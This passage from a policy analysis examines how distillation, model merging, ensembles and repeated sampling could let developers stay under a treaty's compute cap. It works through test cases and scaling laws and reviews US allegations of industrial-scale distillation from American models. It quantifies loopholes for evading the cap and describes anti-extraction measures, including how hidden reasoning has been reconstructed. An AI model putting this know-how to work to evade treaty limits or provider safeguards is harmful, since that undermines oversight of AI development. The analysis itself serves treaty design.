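*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* takes more detailed rates from the same work. For most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute replaces about a hundredfold increase in training compute, after which the benefit levels off. In mathematics and coding, the trade extends further, with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the inference compute replacing a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. In one mathematics test, ten times as many samples helped about as much as five times the training compute.

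At these rates, the tenfold inference compute in case B would be worth between 3 and 10 times the training compute, or 2.7 × 10^24 to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower end seems more realistic for tasks with a good checker. For tasks without one, the direct experiments on averaging and voting suggest a much smaller gain, because the coding and mathematics rates come largely from systems that could pick out the correct sample. The developer could also get most of this gain by sampling one of the ten models ten times, without training the other nine.

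Training a model with a hundredth of the compute saves compute once, but the extra inference compute is needed for every answer. For example, a well-balanced model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have about ten times as many parameters as a 70-billion-parameter model trained with about 10^24. If the small model needs 100 times its normal inference compute to match the large one, it uses less compute overall until each has produced roughly 8 trillion tokens of answers. If it needs 1,000 times, the break-even point is about 0.7 trillion. A company with millions of customers might pass either figure, so *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reasonably suggests that the expense may deter developers, but a government laboratory with a few hundred important problems would stay far below both figures.

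Such a laboratory wouldn't need many chips either. In a week at their rated speed, the sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored could produce about 70 million tokens of finished answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, even using 1,000 times the normal inference compute per answer. Real speeds are lower, but a tenth of that output would still fill dozens of books.

Developers who expect to sample a model many times would also train it differently. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers the compute for pre-training and repeated sampling together, and favours training on more data than the usual balance between model size and data suggests. Under a cap on training compute, more data means a smaller model, which needs less compute for each sample.

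### Testing the model or the system

If much of a system's ability comes from how people use and combine its models, inspectors could test the assembled system instead of each model. Ansari argues for extending regulation to such systems, because capability increasingly comes from repeated sampling, tools and other additions made after training. California's vetoed SB 1047 went a small way towards this. Its definition of a derivative included a copy of a covered model "combined with other software" but, like the fine-tuning clause, missed models that began below the threshold.

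Testing models has practical advantages over testing the systems built from them. A model has an identifiable developer, and inspectors can examine it before release. Systems are far more numerous and change whenever someone edits a few lines of code. For example, a developer can choose more than 10 billion groups of ten from 50 downloadable models.

Inspectors could test each model with many attempts, good tools and the best available checker instead of trying every combination of models, because repeated samples from one strong model often match or beat a mixture. These tests would reveal much of what an ensemble could do with that model. They would miss systems whose parts have complementary skills, such as a router among specialists, so operators would need to submit large systems of this kind for separate testing. A treaty that required this would have to define a large system by the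 inference compute it uses on each task, because the number of models is a poor guide.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Suppose three companies in different countries supply the models, a fourth party writes the program that combines them, and a laboratory runs the result on rented chips. Perhaps none of the suppliers knows what the others' models add. The laboratory knows all the parts and decides what to use them for, so it is the natural party to hold responsible, and its government would answer to the other treaty members. The cloud company that rents out the chips could help enforce this by checking who its customers are and keeping records, though inference is harder to track than a long training run because it arrives as many small requests.

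Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of trained models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but he rated none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the system on its own behalf.

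## Experiments on distillation

Distillation can transfer some of an ensemble's ability to a single student model, which takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size. How much the student gains depends on the measure. In the experiments so far, a teacher improves a student's general prediction of text only modestly, but it can pass on skill in mathematics and programming with very little training.

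### What the teacher has to supply

In the classic form, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the next token. A model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The loss at one position in the text is:

loss = −τ² Σ P(a) ln Q(a), where P(a) = e^(t(a)/τ) / Σ e^(t(b)/τ)

Here t(a) is the teacher's logit for token a, Q is the same expression with the student's logits, and the sums run over the whole vocabulary. The temperature τ controls how much weight unlikely tokens get in the student's training. If the teacher gives three tokens the logits 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 87, 12 and 2 per cent (rounded) at a temperature of 1, and 67, 24 and 9 per cent at a temperature of 2. Developers have often raised the temperature so that students could learn from the less likely tokens. *Distillation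 Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a temperature of 1 works best for language models.

This form normally requires the teacher's weights, because the student needs thousands of probabilities for each token. Busbridge and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, and storing the teacher's output for 2 trillion tokens of text would have taken about 260 petabytes. Keeping only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11. When 30 per cent of the training signal came from the real next token instead of the teacher, the increase was only about 0.01. A company that showed customers only the highest probabilities for each token would therefore still reveal most of what a student needs.

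Training on the teacher's written answers requires much less, and anyone who can question the teacher can do it. The developer collects answers or worked reasoning from the teacher, discards the bad ones if they can be checked, and trains the student on the rest as ordinary text.

A weakness of both methods is that the student studies text it didn't write. In use it has to continue from its own sentences, including its own mistakes, a mismatch that Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, put at the centre of their account. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher grades every token of it. The usual loss at each position is:

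loss = Σ Q(a) ln [Q(a)/P(a)]

This penalises the student for giving a high probability to tokens that the teacher gives a low one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that takes less computation and is the most common in practice. It compares the two models' probabilities only for the token the student wrote. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that seven specialist teachers were combined in this way to train the language model Motif 3.

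The less demanding version needs only one number per token, but the developer must be able to feed the student's text into the teacher and read that number. An ordinary chat service doesn't allow this. Under a treaty, a developer could therefore use any of the three methods with an old model whose weights are published, but could train a student only on the answers of a model behind a chat service.

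### How student loss depends on the teacher

Busbridge and colleagues ran 697 distillations with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. They first fixed the teacher and varied the student's size and data, then fixed the student and varied the teacher's size and data, and finally varied both. All the students learned by matching probabilities. The teacher's size and training data turned out to matter only through the teacher's own loss, L_T. The student's loss followed this law:

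L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d·L₀))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N and D are the student's parameters and training tokens, and L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are fitted constants, with different values from those in the scaling law for ordinary training.

Everything after the plus sign measures how far the student falls short of the teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Improving the teacher therefore improves the student at first but eventually makes it worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which part of a very capable teacher's signal goes to patterns the student can't represent,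 leaving less for patterns it can.

Their constants give a rough prediction for case C, where a student with 14 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens. The table assumes that each teacher had the best balance of size and data for its compute.

| Teacher's training compute (FLOP) | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | 1.855 |
| 10^23 | 1.83 | 1.868 |
| 10^24 (the cap) | 1.71 | 1.832 |
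| 10^25 (case C) | 1.61 | 1.830 |
| 3.7 × 10^26 | 1.50 | 1.840 |

The small differences mean little, because the law fits the experiments to within about 1 per cent, which is 0.02 here, and the larger teachers lie far outside the range it was fitted on. The broad pattern is still informative, since a teacher trained exactly at the cap is almost as useful to this student as one trained with ten times as much compute.

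The teacher in case C also helps less than its size suggests. A 14-billion-parameter model could reach a loss of 1.830 by ordinary training on about 1.9 trillion tokens, which takes 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The teacher therefore roughly doubles the value of the student's own compute, but only to about a sixth of the cap. By Matthew Barnett's formula for recycled models, the student would have to recover 9.2 per cent of its teacher's compute to pass the cap, but it recovers less than 1 per cent.

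More data would not take the student past the cap either. Under the law, even with unlimited data and the best possible teacher, the student's lowest loss is about the same as ordinary training could reach. For 14 billion parameters and these constants, a well-balanced run would reach that loss with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below both earlier estimates from Hoffmann's scaling law.

### Counting the teacher

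The full compute behind one student is approximately:

C ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

Busbridge and colleagues used a slightly more exact formula to compare distillation with ordinary training, counting different terms. The terms are the student's training, the teacher's scoring of the student's text, and the teacher's own training. The subscripts S and T stand for student and teacher.

If only the first term counts, or the first two, distillation usually reaches a given loss with less compute. This advantage disappears as the student approaches the lowest loss possible for its size, after which ordinary training is better. Larger students keep the advantage up to larger compute budgets. Distilling a 500-million-parameter student to a loss of 2.4 took about three-quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and distilling a 10-billion-parameter student to 2.2 took about half. The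 paper labels these two figures as including the teacher's training, but that contradicts its main result, so the figures presumably exclude it.

For a developer who has no teacher and wants one good model of a given size, distillation never beats direct training when the teacher's training compute is included. Distillation can become the better choice if the teacher is used for many students, or if the developer also sells access to it, because its training compute is then spread over more uses.

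In case C, somebody trained the teacher before the treaty began, so the developer uses no compute to train it. But a well-balanced teacher trained with 10^25 FLOP would have around 300 billion parameters and would need about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to score the student's trillion tokens, seven times as much as the student's own training. If the developer instead used that compute to train the student on more text, the loss would fall to about 1.79, lower than with any teacher in the table. The run would also be legal, since it would take less than 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer in case C therefore has little reason to distil for general text prediction.

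### Older estimates of tenfold savings

Before this law existed, policy writers often assumed that distillation cut training compute about tenfold. Pistillo and Villalobos collected the evidence in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* and proposed lowering the legal threshold by that factor for distilled models. Several of their examples are of reductions in model size. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, the language model BERT, and DistilBERT is 40 per cent smaller. Pistillo and Villalobos then assume that a student ten times smaller needs ten times less compute.

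That only follows if both models train on the same number of tokens. The assumption also leaves out performance. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA took a fiftieth of the compute used to train its teacher, LLaMA2-7B. Neither figure shows how much compute ordinary training would have needed to produce an equally good model, which is what a treaty inspector needs to know.

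In the MiniLLM experiments, the best distilled models matched the performance of ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving close to what Busbridge and colleagues later found. The larger savings measured at equal performance in the collection come from programs that learn by trial and error. One such program, with help from several teachers, needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match a program trained from scratch and went on to beat it by 42 per cent. Tenfold savings do occur, but these estimates don't establish them for general language ability.

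### Reasoning learned from DeepSeek-R1

Most of the models in the scaling-law study scored close to chance on a school mathematics test and MMLU, a broad knowledge test, so the law provides almost no evidence about how reasoning transfers.

The best-known evidence on distillation comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it published R1, a large model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek developed this ability mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then used R1 to generate 800,000 samples and trained six smaller open models on them, without using reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

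DeepSeek tested whether a small model could have learned as much without a teacher by giving Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for one of the students, more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The scores are the percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Test | 32B base with reinforcement learning | Same base, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
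| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Even the 14-billion-parameter student, the same size as the one in case C, beat the larger model trained by reinforcement learning on all four tests, scoring 69.7, 93.9, 59.1 and 53.1.

This took very little compute. R1 averaged about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition problems. Even if every training sample had 10,000 tokens, one pass through all 800,000 samples would take a 32-billion-parameter student about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty requires no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could repeat this training several times without notifying anyone.

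However, the students were base models that had already had much longer pre-training than the student in case C would get. They probably already had most of the knowledge they needed, and learned from R1's answers to reason with it at length. The comparison also covers only one reinforcement-learning recipe, from early 2025, and better recipes may have narrowed the gap since.

### Broad ability or only the lessons

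The transfer can be narrow, as the smallest R1 student shows. With 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 28.9 per cent of the AIME problems, three times as many as GPT-4o (9.3 per cent). But it scored lower than GPT-4o on the science questions (33.8 against 49.9) and in programming (16.9 against 32.9). The 32-billion-parameter student did better in all three areas, but unevenly. It closed 78 per cent of the gap between the reinforcement-learning model and R1 in competition mathematics, but only 43 per cent on the science questions, perhaps because those depend more on stored knowledge.

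Work in 2026 has concentrated on teaching one student many subjects. Developers train a specialist for each field and then have the specialists grade the student's attempts. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each, in fields from mathematics to web search. It reports that each question goes only to the relevant specialist, so the teachers' compute doesn't grow with their number.

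The student doesn't always learn every subject. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student with five teachers caught up with the finance teacher but struggled to learn from the medicine and tool-use teachers. The finance teacher had learned by reinforcement learning, while the medicine and tool-use teachers had learned from written examples. The paper suggests starting the student from a merge of its teachers, which brings its attempts closer to text that the teachers can usefully grade.

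Distillation can also damage skills the student already has. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that NVIDIA dealt with this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as an extra teacher for fields that no specialist covered. A developer who wants a broadly capable student therefore needs either teachers for every field or a student that is already broadly capable.

Researchers disagree about how much on-policy grading adds. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports that it works faster and better than training on text from the teacher. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a more recent finding that well-tuned training on fixed data works just as well when there are several teachers, and that merging the specialists' weights alone recovers most of the gain. If the more recent finding holds up, hiding a model's probabilities gives little protection, because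 its written answers are nearly as useful.

On-policy grading doesn't by itself reduce the computation in each update. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) calculates that one update takes about as much computation as in reinforcement learning, or slightly more if the teacher is larger than the student. But with a method that combined on-policy grading and reinforcement learning, students quickly learned the teacher's more concise reasoning, and writing shorter attempts could save more time than running the teacher added.

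Choosing a teacher remains difficult. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a strong teacher may write reasoning too long or complex for a small student to learn from. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) cites pre-training experiments in which larger or longer-trained teachers stopped helping or made students worse, as the scaling law predicts. However, shorter reasoning does not always help. When *Distilled Reinforcement Learning* compared two equally accurate teachers, the one trained to answer briefly produced the weaker student.

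### Students that surpass their teachers

A student model can outperform a weaker teacher. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), every student that learned from a smaller model of the same family had a higher best score than its teacher, though the margin shrank as the teacher approached the student's size. Busbridge and colleagues also found that students could beat their teachers with probability matching, but only while training data was limited. With enough data, a larger student imitated its teacher so closely that its loss rose back towards the teacher's, so part of the student's advantage comes from stopping training early.

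*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a way around this limit. The developer trains a small model with reinforcement learning, compares its probabilities before and after, and trains a larger student on the difference. The student learns the improvement without dropping to the small model's level. This could let a developer do the compute-intensive trial and error on a small model and transfer the improvement to a large one.

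A student can also be distilled from several teachers. In experiments with scarce data, Kim, Kotha and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into one student with 300 million parameters. The student kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of the student's size, and its loss was below the lowest they had estimated an ordinary single model of any size could reach. Even a student taught by one model of identical design reached a lower loss than its teacher. When so little text is repeated many times, a teacher may help mainly by preventing the student from memorising the text.

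None of these experiments produced a smaller student that beat a much stronger teacher overall, which would be more alarming. All six R1 students scored below R1 on every test in the table. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Case C, the old teacher

Only case C draws on a model above the cap, and its danger depends on the task. On general text, the student stays far below the cap, and the developer would gain more by training it longer. On reasoning tasks, a 14-billion-parameter student could come close to its teacher if it had enough prior knowledge. Training on the 1 trillion tokens in case C may not provide enough knowledge, but the developer could legally train on about 12 trillion.

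The old teacher would still be the more capable model, and the draft treaty lets anyone who has it run it. Distillation means its skills take less compute to use, since a 14-billion-parameter model needs about a twentieth of the compute per token of a 300-billion-parameter one. Distillation also gets around the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an old model, because a new student can use up to 10^24. A developer could teach the student what the old model knows and use the rest of the 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve its distilled students substantially but left the experiment to others. How far such a student could surpass an old teacher is the most important unknown in this case.

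### Case D, the taught student

All ten teachers in case D are under the cap and the same size as the student, so the student has no stronger model to copy. The scaling law predicts that a student taught by just one of them would reach a loss of 1.74, slightly worse than the 1.72 it would reach by ordinary training, so any gain has to come from combining the ten.

For a generous upper estimate, suppose the ensemble predicted text as well as a single model trained with all of its 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which the experiments on ensembles make unlikely. Under the same law, the student's loss would then be about 1.70, the same as that of a model of its size trained with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. With a more realistic ensemble, the student's equivalent compute would be close to the cap. The result from Kim, Kotha and colleagues is more favourable, but it applies to a developer who is short of data. The developer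 in case D has enough data unless it works in a specialised field.

Ten specialists would make better teachers than ten general models, because the student could acquire ten sets of skills. The result would be much like the merge in case A, but probably with less interference, because training can correct conflicts that averaging leaves in place. This version would also be harder to catch by counting compute. If only one specialist scores each passage, scoring 2 trillion tokens takes 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 2.8 × 10^24. The student's total under a European-style count then falls from 3.6 × 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^24, barely above the cap.

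The developer can then copy the student, turn the copies into better specialists by reinforcement learning, and distil them into the next student. Each run could stay within the per-run limit while the skills accumulated. No experiment here covers more than one round of this cycle, so it is not yet known whether the gains would continue or fade, as the scaling law suggests they do for general text.

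## Observation: distilled and merged models in use

In an experiment, researchers know what the student model learned from its teacher, but this is much harder to determine for models on the market. Several Chinese companies have come close to the best American models with a fraction of the compute, and the American government attributes much of this to distillation. If that is right, developers short of compute have already benefited from training runs they could not have carried out themselves. But the companies keep their training data secret, and they also had other kinds of help.

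### The allegations against Chinese developers

The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

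The American developers' own reports give a better idea of the volumes. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Anthropic told a Senate committee in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic was reporting an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges.

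*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an estimate that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 learned from about 6.4 billion tokens of written examples. A third of the American material would be 8 to 21 times as much, not larger by "orders of magnitude" as CNAS says. That would be plenty for fine-tuning, but small compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training.

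Writing that text took little compute compared with the largest training runs. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post by backslashN, guesses that the Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, 400 billion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 4 per cent of the European threshold. The models also ran on the American companies' chips, so inspectors who monitored only Chinese data centres would not see this computation.

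CNAS describes four uses for the American models: writing training examples, revealing their step-by-step reasoning, cleaning a developer's existing data, and grading a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Cleaning and grading would be especially hard for treaty inspectors to notice, because the student's training data need not contain any text written by the teacher model.

The evidence that the companies collected this material is stronger than the evidence that it made their models good. The agencies infer that distillation was important from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and CNAS similarly argues that capable firms would be unlikely to make such an effort without benefiting from it. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much the companies gained.

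The case against DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models existed, so only the older GPT models on the list could have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind.

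### Kimi K3

The sharpest dispute concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, it appeared 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its benchmark results, taken at face value, suggested that it had reached the American frontier. Amid speculation that Moonshot had used American companies' intellectual property, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation and raised the possibility of sanctions. The September advisory then alleged that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3.

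The timing limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using the model on 12 June, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The Atlantic Council dates its return to 1 July. That leaves about 18 days of ordinary access before K3's release, which is enough time to collect answers for a late stage of training. Chinese developers can move fast, and CNAS reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. But 18 days is too short to collect the data, pre-train a large model on it and finish the later training, so most of K3's ability probably came from elsewhere. Older American models may have supplied some of it, and the agencies list more than a dozen that Moonshot allegedly used.

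### The replies

China's embassy in Washington rejected the advisory. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). None of the six companies responded immediately.

Chinese officials had been milder in private. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, reports that the officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

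Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In one early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) draws on similar papers and considers distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models.

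Two other specialists think this gives distillation too much credit, though neither denies that it helped. Chan, testifying to a US House committee in April 2026, argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers have published genuine innovations, which American researchers recognise. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, makes the same point in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*.

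### What following American work is worth

A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States in AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The first figure rests mainly on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, judged by public release dates. American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so the analysis suggests adding about two months to their lead.

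The second figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It calculates from the past relationship between compute and capability that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with models distilled from R1, that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

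These figures can be converted into a multiple of compute. If 13 months are equivalent to a factor of 16, and each month is equivalent to the same factor, then distillation's 6.5 months are equivalent to the square root of 16, which is 4. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, likewise explains IFP's result as the equivalent of giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. A factor of four lies between the 2.5-fold saving in the MiniLLM experiments and the tenfold saving that policy writers used to assume. But it multiplies a company's whole stock of compute, including what it uses for experiments and for serving customers, so it can't be applied directly to a cap on single training runs.

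The ChinaTalk analysis suggests that the total benefit of following other companies is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. It calls this benefit "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. A company that trails by a few months can adopt methods its rivals have already shown to work. It can buy the same training data and practice tasks later, perhaps for a tenth of the original price. It can also learn from published research, gossip or stolen secrets. A treaty rule about teacher models would restrict almost none of these other practices.

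IFP's figure of 6.5 months may not measure the effect of distillation alone, because it accounts for almost all of the difference between the 13-month lead that compute predicts and the gap that Epoch AI observed. If cheaper data, borrowed methods or good engineering also narrowed the gap, then either distillation did less than IFP estimates or the compute advantage should have produced a longer lead. Some people argue that Chinese developers use their compute better. The ChinaTalk analysis casts doubt on this, citing Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason for companies with less compute to find improvements faster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined.

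The gap also depends on the test. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones. Distillation that transfers only narrow skills could produce this pattern, but Ihle suggests that developers may be training towards the published tests, perhaps unintentionally.

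CNAS faces the same ambiguity. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag on abstract puzzles. This could be because technical skills are easier to distil, or because the developers concentrated on skills that customers pay for. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. They have neither the data nor the base model, and CNAS estimates that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

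For a treaty, the most important difference is that Chinese companies have been learning from American rivals that release a new model every few months. Under a cap, the best legal teacher models would be those that existed when it began, and a follower would eventually learn all it could from them. The fourfold benefit would then be more like a one-time catch-up than a permanent advantage, unless developers found a way to keep improving their student models afterwards.

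### Cutting students off from their teachers

American developers have started to make their models harder to learn from. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to spot extraction attempts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 per cent. The American agencies also recommend quietly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can switch such customers to a weaker model without telling them.

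Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these measures, and resellers sell access through overseas accounts. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning matters less in programming, because the customer can see the code and the actions the model takes, and can run tests to check whether the code works.

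*Countering Model Distillation* (September 2026), by the American research organisation RAND, argues that technical measures alone would be unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, even if they made it much more expensive or the resulting students much worse. It suggests that broader policy might be needed. This seems even more likely under a treaty, because a state that could not legally train past the cap would have fewer alternatives to distillation. Companies can also protect only the models they keep behind a service. Anyone who has downloaded an old model can query it without limit, unmonitored by a provider.

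The crackdown is hard to use as a test of how much distillation matters, because Washington tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time. Otherwise, a growing American lead after companies hid their models' reasoning would suggest that the reasoning had been valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap may widen to nine months, and it mentions both causes. Zhipu AI has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips, while DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the new protections against distillation.

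### Merging in released models

Merging has caused no comparable dispute, and developers describe it openly. Many public merges come from hobbyists and small firms. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a free merging program, reports that people had already merged thousands of models and that some of the merged models ranked among the best open models on a public leaderboard.

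The Japanese company Sakana AI reported one of the clearest gains from merging. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba and colleagues combined a Japanese-language model with two mathematics models, all fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter base, using a search program to try many ways of weighting them. The best single model solved 30 per cent of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, and a merged model of the same size solved 52 per cent. None of the three original models was good at both Japanese and mathematics, which fits the experimental finding that merging mainly combines existing skills.

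Large developers use merging more modestly, usually to average several versions of one model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two instances at Meta. Near the end of pre-training, Meta averaged successive saved versions of the model from the same run, and in later training it averaged models from experiments with different data and settings. Google did something similar with Gemma 2. Neither company reported how much the averaging alone improved its models.

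The Allen Institute for AI reported in 2024 that it ran the final phase of pre-training for its 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model three times, with 50 billion tokens in a different order each time, and averaged the three resulting models. In its tests, such averages performed as well as a single run or better. The two additional runs added only about 2.5 per cent to the model's training compute, because the main run had already used about 4 trillion tokens. A developer who left them out of its count would barely change the total. None of these reports describes a merge that made a model perform like one trained with several times the compute.

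### Leading models below the American threshold

The strongest evidence against a 10^26 threshold is Jared Kaplan's disclosure, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that most of the Claude models released that year stayed below it. As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, no borrowed model was involved. According to backslashN, the count includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get under the threshold by leaving out the later stages of training.

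机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan also predicts a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A limit on a company's total compute could therefore slow it down where a limit on each run would not.

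According to IT之家, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. He expects the lower threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic supports, to affect Anthropic more than most other companies because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov points out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the disclosure. He guesses that the first Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 and thinks that improvements found since then are worth a factor of about three, so a developer could now match it with 10^26. He also suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, distillation within one company helped keep a strong model under the threshold, and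 California's law would not have counted the teacher's training. Nesov's account is informed speculation, and Kaplan and McCandlish credit better algorithms.

The disclosure is less damaging to the much lower cap of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. A model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP would exceed that cap almost a hundredfold, and nobody has shown that a developer can build a frontier model within it. The margin may not last, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a given model. At an estimated sixfold improvement a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two and a half years. At the lower estimate of 2.8-fold, this would happen in about four and a half years.

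## Counting the compute of every contributing model

A treaty could keep its cap in FLOP but have inspectors count inherited compute along with the latest run. They could do this in several ways, which give very different results for the four test cases.

### Four counting rules

The final-run rule counts only the compute used in one line of training, from random starting weights to the finished model. For the merge in case A, that line is the base run plus one copy's further training, which comes to 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

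The family-tree rule adds every training run that contributed to the model, plus the compute that teachers used to produce their lessons:

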